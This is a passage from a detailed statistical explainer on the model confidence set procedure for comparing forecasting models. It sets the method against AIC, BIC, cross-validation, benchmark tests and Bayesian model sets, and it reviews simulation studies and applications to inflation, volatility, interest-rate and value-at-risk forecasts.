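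Bernardi and Catania compared 40 volatility models on 2,000 days of forecasts of large financial losses, using T_max and 5,000 resamples. The run took 6.8 minutes with the 2014 version of the package. At α = 0.20 the procedure removed nine models and kept 31.

Most published comparisons include too few models for computing time or memory to be a problem. *Large-scale model comparison with fast model confidence sets* (Barde, 2025) reviews the 200 most cited papers that use the procedure and finds a median of 11 models and a maximum of 1,176. It also presents an algorithm that reverses the elimination, starting with two models and adding the others one at a time. At each step, the algorithm calculates only the new model's differences from those already included, then updates the ranking and the p-values. Barde proves that this gives the same result as elimination with T_R. The time grows with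 the square of m instead of the cube, and the memory grows in proportion to m. He applied the algorithm to 4,800 volatility models, whose pairwise differences for 1,000 resamples would have taken about 184 gigabytes to store. The algorithm can also add models to a finished comparison, so different research groups could build up a shared one.

### Nested models and estimated parameters

The bootstrap treats the table of losses as given, but most forecasting models have parameters estimated from data. This causes the most trouble for nested models, where one is a special case of another. Suppose outcomes vary at random around zero with a variance of 1. A small model always forecasts zero, and a larger one forecasts the average of the past R outcomes. The larger model allows for the true average of zero but has to estimate it, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1/R, against 1 for the small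 model.

If the forecaster uses all past data, the estimation sample size R grows during the evaluation. The expected loss difference falls from 0.017 in the 60th period to 0.002 in the 500th, so the loss differences are not stationary. Their variance also shrinks towards zero, which is why the normal approximation for tᵢⱼ can fail even in a long record.

As a remedy, Hansen and colleagues use a moving window of fixed length, or rolling window, an approach they take from Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White. If the forecaster in the example always uses the latest 60 observations, the expected difference stays at 1/60, and the small model is the only best model in every period. With a rolling window, however, each candidate is a model together with a window length, so a larger model may lose only because 60 observations are too few to estimate it well. If its extra variables have some predictive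 value, it might win with a long enough window.

Another option is to estimate the parameters once, from data before the evaluation period, and keep them fixed. The result then applies only to those particular estimates. A third option is to replace the equivalence test with one designed for nested models. Hansen and colleagues note that the coverage theorem would still hold with a suitable test and elimination rule, but they do not develop such a test.

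A related difficulty arises when analysts compare regressions by log-likelihood on the data used to fit them. If two nested models fit equally well in the population, the difference between their log-likelihoods stays within a limited range as the length of the record, n, grows. For two equally good models that are not nested, the difference typically grows with the square root of n. The bootstrap of Hansen and colleagues allows for the larger variation in both cases, so its critical values are too high for nested pairs. The test then rejects too rarely, which makes the set larger than necessary but does not threaten its coverage. If one model does fit better in the population, the difference grows in proportion to n, so the test can still detect it in a long record.

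How forecasters estimate parameters can matter a great deal in practice. The inflation study of Stock and Watson used all past data, and Hansen and colleagues computed sets for both schemes. They describe the results as very similar, which is true of consumer prices from 1984 to 1996, where the 75 per cent set contains 18 of the 19 forecasts with a rolling window and 17 with a growing one. For 1970 to 1983 the sets differ much more:

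| Price measure, 1970–1983 | Rolling window | Growing window |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | 7 models | 3 models |
| Household consumption index | 9 models | 1 model |

The two schemes produce different forecasts, so their sets may differ. The growing window's smaller sets are not evidence that the data were more informative, because their stated coverage assumes stationarity, which is implausible for those forecasts.

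## How do its output and guarantee differ from those of AIC, BIC, cross-validation and benchmark tests?

Instead of a model confidence set, an analyst could apply a single-model criterion, a benchmark test or a Bayesian calculation to the same candidates and data. A benchmark test compares one model, chosen in advance, with all the others. A Bayesian calculation gives each model a probability of being the one that correctly describes how the data arise.

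| Method | Output | Guarantee | Main conditions | Output when data are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | one model | loss close to the lowest available, in large samples | true model not on the list | one model |
| BIC | one model | selects the true model, in large samples | true model on the list | one model, often too small |
| Cross-validation | one model | like AIC or BIC, depending on the split | order of observations irrelevant | one model |
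| Diebold-Mariano test | verdict on two forecasts | false rejection rate of α | pair chosen in advance | usually no rejection |
| Reality check, SPA test | verdict on a benchmark | false rejection rate of at most α | benchmark chosen in advance | benchmark usually stands |
| Bayesian set | group of models | contains the true model with probability 1 − α, given the data and the priors | true model on the list | depends heavily on the priors |
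| Model confidence set | group of models | contains all the best models with probability at least 1 − α, in long records | stationary loss differences | most or all models |

### What AIC and BIC guarantee

A selection rule is consistent if the probability that it selects the best model tends to one as the sample grows. Ding and colleagues explain that the BIC is consistent when the true model is among the candidates. For example, if the data come from a model with two past values and the candidates also include one with three, both are correct, but the BIC selects the smaller as the sample grows. If no candidate is true, the best one usually gets larger as data accumulate, so there is no fixed best model to select.

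The AIC has a different property, called asymptotic efficiency. Let a model's excess loss be its expected loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true process. The efficiency of a selection is

lowest excess loss on the list / excess loss of the selected model

and a rule is asymptotically efficient if this ratio tends to one. The AIC achieves this when the true model is not on the list, and the BIC achieves it when the true model is.

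Ding and colleagues compared the two criteria on 100 simulated series of 500 observations, with autoregressions of up to fifteen past values as candidates:

| How the series arose | Efficiency, AIC | Efficiency, BIC | Past values selected, AIC | Past values selected, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three past values | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| Ten past values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |
| Moving average (no candidate true) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |

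The BIC did much better when the true model was small and on the list. In the second row the true model was also on the list, but 500 observations were too few to estimate its ten coefficients well, and the BIC selected about four past values on average. The BIC is still consistent for that process, but it would need longer series to select the true model reliably. *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) notes that either criterion can be more efficient in finite samples, depending on the sample size and on unknown parameters.

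*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) cites a proof by Yuhong Yang that no rule for regression can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. A rule is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error over a class of possible truths shrinks as fast as any method allows. Efficiency for one fixed truth is a weaker requirement, and Ding and colleagues describe a "bridge criterion" that combines it with consistency.

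### Why these are not coverage statements

Neither property gives a probability for the sample at hand. Adding one useless parameter to a true model lowers −2 log L by a random amount that approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The AIC selects the larger model when this amount exceeds 2, which happens in about 16 per cent of samples, however large they are. The BIC does so when the amount exceeds log n, which happens in 3.2 per cent of samples of 100 observations and 1.3 per cent of samples of 500.

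Now suppose the extra parameter does matter, but only slightly, so that its estimate divided by its standard error averages 0.1 × √n. The larger model is then the only correct one, and the criteria select it with these probabilities:

| Observations | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 1,600 | above 0.99 | 0.90 |

The BIC is consistent, so its probability of selecting the correct model tends to one as the sample grows. At any given sample size, however, that probability is lower when the effect is weaker, and the analyst does not know how strong the effect is. An analyst with 400 observations therefore cannot attach a level of confidence to the selected model.

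The guarantee for a model confidence set also depends on large samples. With two candidates, the record has to be long enough for the average loss difference to be approximately normal, but it need not be long enough to show which model is better.

### Cross-validation

According to Ding and colleagues, cross-validation resembles the AIC if the share of data used for scoring shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, as when the analyst leaves out one observation at a time. It resembles the BIC if the share used for fitting shrinks toward zero instead. The usual five or ten folds meet neither condition.

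Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, shows the difficulty with the nested pair described earlier, in which one model always forecasts zero, the true average, and the other forecasts the average of the fitting data. The zero forecast is better, but the other model gets the lower score whenever chance errors in the scoring data favour it. For a single split, the probability of this mistake works out as

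arctan(2 × √(fitting observations / scoring observations)) / π

In the formula, the probability depends only on the ratio of the two parts, so more data do not help if the ratio stays the same. The probability is 0.45 with a nine-to-one split, 0.42 with four-to-one and 0.35 with equal parts. It falls to 0.19 if the analyst fits the models to a tenth of the data and scores them on the rest.

According to Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation fail to find the best model in simple regressions because the better model's advantage and the noise in the comparison shrink at the same rate as the sample grows. Ding and colleagues demonstrated a related paradox by comparing a correct regression with one that had a useless extra variable. With 20 observations for fitting and 80 for scoring, cross-validation chose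 the correct regression in 98.3 per cent of 1,000 simulations. With 220 for fitting and 280 for scoring, it did so in only 92.5 per cent, because the extra fitting data made the two regressions harder to tell apart.

Ordinary cross-validation selects one model, whereas Lei's 2017 method returns a set. For each candidate, the analyst tests the hypothesis that no other fitted model has a lower expected loss, and keeps the candidate if the test does not reject at significance level α. In large samples, the set contains the best fitted model with probability of about 1 − α. For any α below 0.5, it also contains the ordinary cross-validation winner if the analyst uses enough bootstrap draws.

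An analyst who wants a single model can take the smallest one in the set. Lei tested this rule on 16 candidate regressions, with samples of 40 to 640 observations and 100 simulated data sets for each setting. With 40 observations, the rule often chose too small a model and did worse than the competing methods. With 320 or more, it chose the correct model every time, whereas ordinary cross-validation did not improve as the sample grew.

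These sets have a different target from the set Hansen and colleagues proposed. Lei's method concerns models as fitted to part of the data, and it assumes independent observations, so it does not apply directly to a monthly inflation series. Both methods use loss differences, which helps to keep the set small. Kissel and Lei (2022) note in *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* that a set built from each model's loss separately often contains too many models, because it ignores the correlation between losses.

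### The case for returning one model

A forecaster who has to publish one number for next year's inflation can't get it from a set of ten models alone, and the procedure has no rule for choosing among them. The AIC's guarantee also concerns the loss of the selected model, which is what matters to this forecaster. As the two-model example showed, choosing the worse of two nearly equal models adds almost nothing to that loss.

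This is a good argument for choosing a model with a criterion, but the set is still useful. With either of the standard test statistics, the model with the lowest average loss always stays in the set, since its shortfall against every other model is zero or negative. An analyst can therefore publish that model's forecast and report the set beside it. Readers need the set if they want to draw conclusions from the choice of model as well as use the forecast.

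### Confidence sets for the best model by AIC or BIC

Analysts can use information criteria and confidence sets together. Hansen and colleagues built confidence sets for regressions, defining the best model as the one with the lowest expected value of a criterion calculated from the data used for fitting. Their equivalence test uses the largest difference in criterion value between any two models still in the set, and their elimination rule drops the model with the highest value.

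The block bootstrap works as before, except that the analyst refits every regression to each resample. Recentring removes the penalties, so the same resamples can be used for both the AIC and the BIC.

Hansen and colleagues also changed the penalty in AIC and BIC. The usual penalty is based on the number of parameters, which measures overfitting correctly only if the model is correctly specified. They replaced that number with a bootstrap estimate of how much each regression overfits, called the effective degrees of freedom.

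Their simulation had six possible explanatory variables, X1 to X6, but only X1 affected the outcome, accounting for half of its variance. They compared 12 regressions, six with X1 and six without, in 10,000 simulated samples for each setting. The table shows how often the 90 per cent set contained four of the regressions when the correlation between the variables was 0.3:

| Variables in the regression | AIC-type, n = 50 | AIC-type, n = 100 | AIC-type, n = 500 | BIC-type, n = 50 | BIC-type, n = 100 | BIC-type, n = 500 |
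|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| X1, X2 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.566 | 0.402 | 0.207 |
| X1 to X6 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.203 | 0.059 | 0.006 |
| X2 only | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With 500 observations, the BIC-type set always contained the correct regression and contained the nearest larger regression in about 21 per cent of samples. The AIC-type set contained that larger regression in about 96 per cent of samples, almost the same share as with 50 observations.

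The difference comes from the penalties. Adding X2 lowers −2 log L by about 1 on average and raises the AIC penalty by 2, so the rival's AIC is about 1 higher on average at every sample size. Its BIC is higher by log n − 1 on average, a gap that grows from 2.9 at 50 observations to 5.2 at 500. Because the AIC gap does not grow with the data, the power condition in the coverage theorem fails for these two regressions under the AIC. The best model remains in the set, but more observations do not remove the rival.

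Choosing by BIC alone would select the rival over the correct regression in only about 1.3 per cent of samples of 500. The model confidence set contains the rival much more often because the procedure does not eliminate a model for being only slightly behind.

Wrong models are much harder to exclude when the variables are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 and 50 observations, the BIC-type set contained the wrong regression, which used only X2, in 88 per cent of samples. This share fell to 49 per cent with 100 observations and to zero with 500.

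### What the data could say about interest-rate rules

Hansen and colleagues applied the same method to Taylor rules, which relate a central bank's interest rate to inflation and the state of the economy. They used the US federal funds rate over the 112 quarters from 1979 to 2006. Of the 25 candidate regressions, 24 were Taylor-type rules that combined past inflation with three measures of economic activity: the output gap (the deviation of output from its trend), a similar gap for unemployment, and labour costs. Half of these rules also included the previous quarter's interest rate. The 25th regression used only that previous rate.

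The 90 per cent sets contained 13 regressions under the AIC-type criterion and 10 under the BIC-type. A third criterion, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures fit without rewarding smaller models, and it also kept 13. The data clearly excluded the 12 rules without the previous interest rate, whose MCS p-values were all 0.01 or lower. They could exclude little else. These are the p-values for some of the regressions that include the previous rate:

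| Other variables | Kullback-Leibler | AIC-type | BIC-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Inflation, output gap (one quarter) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Inflation, output gap (two quarters) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Inflation, labour costs (one quarter) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Output gap, unemployment gap (two quarters) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Each criterion ranks a different regression first, so an analyst who reported only the top-ranked one would reach a different conclusion about monetary policy depending on the penalty. All three sets also contain the regression with no inflation or activity variable, so the data do not establish that any Taylor rule fits better than the previous quarter's rate alone.

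Scarce data only partly explains the size of the AIC-type set. The regression with only the previous rate is a special case of the 12 others that include that rate, and the simulation showed that the AIC-type set tends to keep larger versions of a good model at any sample size. The 10 regressions in the BIC-type set are better evidence that the record was too short.

### Tests against a benchmark

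The Diebold-Mariano test compares two forecasts chosen in advance, using the same ratio as the pairwise statistic in a model confidence set. If the analyst repeats the test for many models, some model is likely to seem to beat the benchmark by luck, a problem known as data snooping. Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, calculate that 40 independent tests at the 5 per cent level produce at least one false rejection with a probability of 0.87.

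Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the single hypothesis that no competitor has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The test statistic is the largest average lead of any competitor over the benchmark, and a bootstrap gives the critical value for the case where all the competitors are exactly as good as the benchmark.

Corradi and Distaso point out a weakness. Adding a very poor model does not raise the largest lead, but it does raise the critical value. Suppose one competitor is truly better, with an average lead expected to be 2.5 standard errors. The others are too poor ever to come first, and the statistics are independent and have the same variance. At the 5 per cent level, the test detects the better model with these probabilities:

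| Competitors | Critical value | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The better model alone | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| With 9 poor models | 2.57 | 0.47 |
| With 99 poor models | 3.28 | 0.22 |

Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability (SPA) reduces this problem. It divides each competitor's lead over the benchmark by its standard error and stops clearly inferior competitors from raising the critical value. A competitor is clearly inferior if it trails the benchmark by at least √(2 log log n) standard errors, or about 1.9 with 470 periods. Corradi and Distaso add that nobody can show this test to be more powerful than the reality check in every case.

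Both tests suit an analyst with a natural benchmark, such as a forecast already in use. A rejection shows that at least one competitor is better, but not which models are the best. If the test does not reject, the benchmark may be among the best, and so may many of its competitors. An analyst with a model confidence set can also assess the benchmark by checking whether it is in the set.

An analyst could instead run an SPA test with each model in turn as the benchmark and keep every model that the test does not reject. Hansen and colleagues note that to cover all the best models at once, each of the m tests would have to use the level α/m. This Bonferroni correction reduces power. With ten models and an overall level of 5 per cent, each test runs at 0.5 per cent. If the nine rivals' estimated leads over the benchmark are independent, the critical value rises from 2.53 to 3.26. If only one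 rival is better than the benchmark, and its expected lead is 2.53 standard errors, the test would then reject the benchmark with a probability of about 0.23 instead of 0.50. Restoring the original probability would take a forecast record about two-thirds longer.

The correction is needed only because several models may tie for best. If only one model is best, the set excludes it only when the test that uses it as the benchmark rejects, so every test could use the full level α. Lei's cross-validation method does this. Each best model then has a probability of about 1 − α of being in the set, but the probability that the set contains all of them may be lower.

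SPA tests also lose power because their null hypothesis allows competitors to be worse than the benchmark by any amount. The correct critical value depends on how many competitors are exactly as good as the benchmark, which the analyst does not know. The equivalence test avoids this problem because its null hypothesis is that all the models in the working set are equally good.

### Bayesian sets of models

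A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior probability for each model and a prior distribution for its parameters, then updates them with the data to get a posterior probability for each model. To build a 95 per cent set, the analyst adds models, starting with the most probable, until their posterior probabilities total 0.95.

The Bayesian 95 per cent is the probability, given the data and the priors, that the particular set computed from this record contains the true model. For a model confidence set, 95 per cent is the share of repeated records in which the procedure would include all the best models. The Bayesian probability is closer to what most readers want to know, but it depends on the priors and on the assumption that one of the candidates is true.

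That assumption matters a lot when all the candidates are wrong. Suppose two models are equally far from the truth, have the same number of parameters and start with equal prior probabilities. In each independent period, the difference between their log-likelihoods has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n periods, the total difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √n, and one model gets a posterior probability above 0.95 whenever the total exceeds about 2.94 in either direction. This happens in 14 per cent of samples of 100 periods, 46 per cent of samples of 400 and 71 per cent of samples of 1,600. A 95 per cent model confidence set based on the same log-likelihoods would drop one of the two models in only about 5 per cent of samples of any length.

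*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports that, in well-known applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, posterior probabilities tended to concentrate almost entirely on one model even when the models did not differ greatly on other measures of fit.

In large samples, a model's posterior probability under equal priors is roughly proportional to exp(−BIC/2). Applying this formula to the BIC-type values that Hansen and colleagues report for Taylor rules gives a posterior probability of about 0.81 for the rule with inflation and labour costs and 0.14 for the rule with inflation and the output gap, each with one quarter of past data. These two rules make up a 90 per cent Bayesian set, while the model confidence set contains ten regressions. The regression with only the previous interest rate has a posterior probability below 0.01 but an MCS p-value of 0.63.

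When the BIC uses the ordinary parameter counts, the output-gap rule ranks first instead, with a probability of about 0.73, and the 90 per cent set contains three models.

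## How often do the sets contain the best models, and how large are they?

The coverage guarantee holds in the limit as the sample grows, and an analyst can't check it on real data because the best models are unknown. Hansen and colleagues therefore tested the procedure on samples of ordinary length, using simulated losses for models whose expected losses they had set themselves. They counted how often the 90 per cent set contained all the best models and how many models it kept.

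### A simulation with known best models

In the main design, each simulated record has 250 periods and covers 10, 40 or 100 models. Every model's loss has a variance of 1. The expected losses rise in equal steps from the best model to the worst, with a total gap of λ/√250. At λ = 20, this gap is 1.26, and with 100 models each step is about 0.013. At λ = 0, all the models are equally good, so removing any of them is an error. The parameter ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two models, and φ controls how strongly turbulent periods cluster. For each combination of settings, Hansen and colleagues simulated 2,500 records and used 1,000 bootstrap resamples with blocks of two periods.

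The published results do not come from the test that the article describes. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”*, explain that a programming error replaced T_max, the largest of the ratios tᵢ., with T_min, the smallest. Niels Aka found the error when he replicated the simulation. A test based on T_min rejects equal performance when one model does much better than the group, but the elimination rule then drops whichever model looks worst, even if the evidence against that model is weak. The test and the rule are therefore coherent only in special cases, and Hansen and colleagues do not recommend combining them.

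These are the published results for 100 models when volatility is constant (φ = 0):

| λ | Gap between best and worst | Coverage, ρ = 0 | Average size, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.880 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.975 | 59.9 | 43.9 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.973 | 32.3 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 1.26 | 0.975 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
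| 40 | 2.53 | 0.981 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

With equal models and constant volatility, coverage is between 0.87 and 0.90 for all three list lengths. The simulation error in each figure is about 0.006, so the small shortfall from the stated 0.90 is real. The result would be the same for T_max. When all the models are equal, coverage depends only on the first test, and because the simulated losses are symmetric around their mean, the lowest ratio is as likely to be extreme as the highest. With strong volatility clustering (φ = 0.8), coverage rises to between 0.93 and 0.98.

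When there is a single best model, the set contains it in at least about 97 per cent of records in every setting, as expected from the corollary to the coverage theorem.

Correlation makes the sets smaller because the variance of a loss difference in this design is 2(1 − ρ). Raising ρ from 0 to 0.75 halves the standard deviation of the difference, which should have the same effect as doubling every gap. The simulated average sizes are almost identical, at 32.5 for λ = 5 and ρ = 0.75 and 32.3 for λ = 10 and ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.95, 250 periods are as informative as 5,000 with uncorrelated losses.

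The sizes also show how far down the ranking the set reaches. At λ = 20 and ρ = 0, the true gap between the 17th-best model and the best is 0.20, or about 2.3 standard errors of a loss difference over 250 periods. At ρ = 0.95, the gap for the fourth-best model is 0.038, or 1.9 standard errors. In both cases the set keeps roughly the models within two standard errors of the best.

In a second design, Hansen and colleagues compared ten models, of which one, two or five were equally good and the others were worse by 0.2. With one best model, the procedure needed about 800 periods to remove the nine inferior ones. With two or five best models, it needed about 500. Eight hundred periods is a little over three years of daily trading data, or 67 years of monthly data. A gap of this size is hard for any test to detect. With uncorrelated losses, a two-model test at the 10 per cent level would detect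 it in only 72 per cent of 250-period records, even if the analyst had chosen the pair in advance.

The programming error also affects this design. When Hansen and colleagues reran both simulations with coherent tests, T_max was conservative and gave relatively large sets, while T_R gave smaller sets with proper coverage. This is probably because each elimination removes the worst score, so the highest remaining score is lower than the bootstrap assumes. T_R also depends on the best score, which elimination does not change. Hansen and colleagues now recommend T_R, but the R package MCS still uses T_max by default.

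With an incoherent test, the set can leave out some of the best models far more often than it should. An earlier simulation in *Choosing the Best Volatility Models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2003) compared T_R with a semi-quadratic statistic, which sums the squares of all the pairwise ratios. In one setting, 50 of 100 models were equally good and the rest were worse by 0.19. The 90 per cent set contained all 50 best models in 90.8 per cent of records with T_R, but in only 44.0 per cent with the semi-quadratic statistic. With ten models the figures were 92.2 and 88.5 per cent. The package rugarch reports a set for each statistic, and with many candidates the semi-quadratic one may fall well short of its stated coverage.

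### Nineteen inflation forecasts in two periods

The inflation study applies the procedure to 19 twelve-month-ahead forecasts, for consumer prices and for the price index of household consumption. Hansen and colleagues split the record at the end of 1983, as Stock and Watson had done. The sets, all from the faulty program, have these sizes:

| Price measure and period | 90% set | 75% set |
|---|---|---|
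| Consumer prices, 1970–1983 | 9 | 7 |
| Household consumption, 1970–1983 | 13 | 9 |
| Consumer prices, 1984–1996 | 19 | 18 |
| Household consumption, 1984–1996 | 19 | 18 |

Hansen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the behaviour of inflation, which was volatile and persistent in the earlier period and smooth in the later one. When inflation hardly moves, most forecasts make similar errors, so the record contains little evidence about which is better. The length of the record does not explain the contrast, because the periods contain 168 and 153 months. The seven models that remain in the set for consumer prices in the earlier period all use measures of economic activity or the labour market, such as building permits, manufacturing and trade, and payroll employment.

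The forecast that repeats last month's inflation rate is in none of the 75 per cent sets but is in some 90 per cent sets, although the article's introduction states that it never ends up in the set. For 1984 to 1996, its MCS p-values are 0.122 for consumer prices and 0.113 for household consumption, so both 90 per cent sets include it and therefore exclude nothing. Its mean squared error for consumer prices was more than three times that of the best forecast.

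A forecast can leave the set when only its competitors change. In their appendix, Hansen and colleagues also estimated the other models on a growing window instead of a rolling one. The forecast that repeats last month's inflation rate requires no estimation, so it stayed the same, but its p-value for consumer prices fell from 0.122 to 0.003. Its p-value is also below 0.001 in a second comparison of 24 forecasts, which includes averages of many individual forecasts and models based on a few common factors.

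The second comparison has an even larger effect on the Phillips curve forecast based on unemployment. For consumer prices from 1984 to 1996, its p-value is 0.736 among the 19 forecasts and 0.022 among the 24, although its root mean squared error is 1.388 in both. A model can be among the best on one list and inferior to something on another, so a forecaster can make a set smaller by adding good candidates. The number of models left in the set depends on the list as well as the data.

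Hansen and colleagues use the sets to reconcile Stock and Watson's support for the Phillips curve with Atkeson and Ohanian's rejection of it. Stock and Watson used last month's inflation rate as the benchmark, while Atkeson and Ohanian used the past year's rate. But the 75 per cent set for 1984 to 1996 contains both the past-year forecast and the Phillips curve, so the data do not show that either is better. The past-year forecast does have the lowest average loss, which supports Atkeson and Ohanian.

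### Fifty-five volatility models

The 2003 study asks which model best forecasts the daily volatility of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Hansen and colleagues estimated 55 models on 1,000 trading days and scored their forecasts on the next 802, keeping the parameters fixed. Nobody observes volatility directly, so they measured it from prices within each day. They used squared error and absolute error as losses. The published p-values give these set sizes:

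| Loss | Test | 75% set | 90% set | 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | T_R | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Squared error | Semi-quadratic | 8 | 19 | 25 |
| Absolute error | T_R | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Absolute error | Semi-quadratic | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under absolute error, the 90 per cent set contains only VGARCH12, a model that allows volatility to respond more to bad news than to good news. Hansen and colleagues explain that absolute error is less sensitive to a few very large mistakes, so the same data can be more informative. But the size of the set depends heavily on α. With T_R, 23 other models have an MCS p-value of 0.054, so the set grows from one model at the 90 per cent level to 24 at the 95 per cent level. The 90 per cent set alone therefore makes the evidence for VGARCH12 look much more decisive than it is.

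Under squared error, NAGARCH22 has the fifth-highest average loss of the 55 models, 2.012, but it is in the 75 per cent set with T_R. The much simpler GARCH11 is excluded, with a p-value of 0.020, although its loss is lower, at 1.703. Most models' losses have a correlation above 0.99 with the group's average loss, but for NAGARCH22 the correlation is 0.964. The standard error of its shortfall is 2.8 times that of GARCH11, so the test cannot rule out that its high loss was due to chance.

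### How strong must the signal be?

Some critics argue that the sets are usually too large to be useful. Aparicio and López de Prado (2018), in *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, simulated a fund manager who compares 50 or 100 trading strategies over 250 days, about a year of trading. One strategy was truly better than the others. They measured its quality by the Sharpe ratio, the average annual return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of annual returns. With the T_R statistic, the set shrank to the best strategy alone only if that strategy's Sharpe ratio was above 7. With T_max, almost all the strategies survived at any ratio below 10. They put the S&P 500's ratio at 0.38 between 1996 and 2014, and even the best hedge funds typically average below 2.

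A rough calculation explains this high threshold. Over one year, the difference between the measured Sharpe ratios of two independent strategies has a standard error of about 1.4. If 100 such strategies were equally good, T_R would exceed about 4.3 in 5 per cent of records, so 4.3 is the critical value. For a superior strategy's expected lead to reach that value within a year, its Sharpe ratio must exceed the others' by about 6 (4.3 × 1.4). If its ratio were 2 and the others' were 1, its expected lead would take about 37 years to reach the critical value.

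This result depends on the strategies being independent. Aparicio and López de Prado acknowledge that returns are often correlated and that correlation would reduce the sample needed. If every pair had a correlation of 0.95, the required sample would fall from 37 years to less than two.

In one simulation, the strategies in the set did no better on new data than the ones it excluded. Apart from the best strategy, all of them were equally good, so those that stayed in the set had no advantage over those that did not. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the best model, but membership in the set is not necessarily a sign of quality.

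They also found that the procedure excluded a large share of the strategies when it had only twelve quarterly Sharpe ratios for each, even though all the strategies were equally good. This result is harder to reconcile with the guarantee, but twelve observations are probably too few for the bootstrap to estimate the standard errors reliably.

### Forecasts of rare losses

Banks forecast their value at risk, such as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, tested the procedure on simulated forecasts of this kind. In one comparison, the five candidates included the true model, which had been used to generate the data and allowed for both changing volatility and frequent extreme returns. Another candidate had the right volatility but assumed normally distributed returns, so it underestimated the risk of large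 losses. A third assumed constant volatility. The table shows how often the 75 per cent procedure with T_max eliminated these three models in the most extreme market Bauer simulated, and the average number of models it kept out of all five:

| Days of forecasts | True model | Normal returns | Constant volatility | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 126 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
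| 251 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 3.5 |

A 75 per cent set should exclude the best model in at most a quarter of records, but with 63-day records it excluded the true model in about half. With records of up to 1,000 days, the procedure excluded the true model more often than it excluded the model that underestimated risk.

The cause is the loss function. The usual loss for a 1 per cent value at risk multiplies the forecast error by 0.01 when the portfolio's actual loss is below the forecast and by 0.99 when it is above. Bauer gives the example of a portfolio worth $1,000,000, for which the true model forecasts $26,147 and the normal model $22,995. On an ordinary day the true model scores worse by 1 per cent of the gap, or about $32. It scores better only on days when the portfolio loses more than the normal model's forecast,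 and its advantage reaches about $3,120 when the loss exceeds both forecasts. The probability that a 63-day record contains no loss above the normal model's forecast is about 0.4. In those records the normal model scores slightly better every day, so the estimated standard error is very low and the test rejects the true model on apparently strong evidence.

The procedure works much better at less extreme levels. For a 10 per cent value at risk and 2,500 days, it eliminated the normal model in 98 per cent of records and the true model in only 1 per cent. However, a fourth candidate, with the right distribution but a simpler volatility equation, stayed in the set in about half of them. Bauer concludes that even ten years of daily data are not enough to identify the best model. A longer list of candidates also weakens the procedure. Adding five models made it eliminate two of the inferior ones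 between 11 and 20 per cent less often.

### Is a large set the right answer?

Hansen and colleagues regard it as "a strength" that the set is large when the data contain little information. They add that a model stays in the set until the data show it to be inferior, so not every model in the set is good.

This answers much of the complaint about trading strategies. Even if the manager had chosen just two strategies in advance, with Sharpe ratios of 2 and 1, a 5 per cent test would need about eight years of returns for the expected lead to reach its critical value. Picking the top scorer instead would usually give the wrong strategy. If one of 100 independent strategies had a ratio of 2 and the rest had 1, the best would have the highest measured ratio after a year in only about 8 per cent of records. A large set correctly shows that a year is too short to identify the best strategy.

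The reply is weaker when the procedure makes the set large. T_max and T_R can give very different sets from the same losses, so a large set from T_max may reflect a conservative test more than uninformative data. Hansen and colleagues call it "somewhat disappointing" that the procedure kept 13 of the 25 interest-rate regressions. They attribute this to both the limited data and the strict requirement to avoid removing even one best model. An analyst can at least compare the sets from both statistics to judge how much of the size comes from the data, provided the published set comes from the statistic chosen in advance.

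Bauer's results challenge the reply more directly, because the reply assumes that scarce data lead to large sets. For the 1 per cent value at risk, sets were smaller on average with 63 days of data than with 251, and more likely to exclude the true model. When losses depend on rare events, a small set from a short record can therefore mean that those events have not happened yet. Bauer advises against using such short records to choose which models to average, and finds that at the 1 per cent level the procedure needs at least a year of daily data to reach its stated coverage.

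## How should a set containing several models be read and used?

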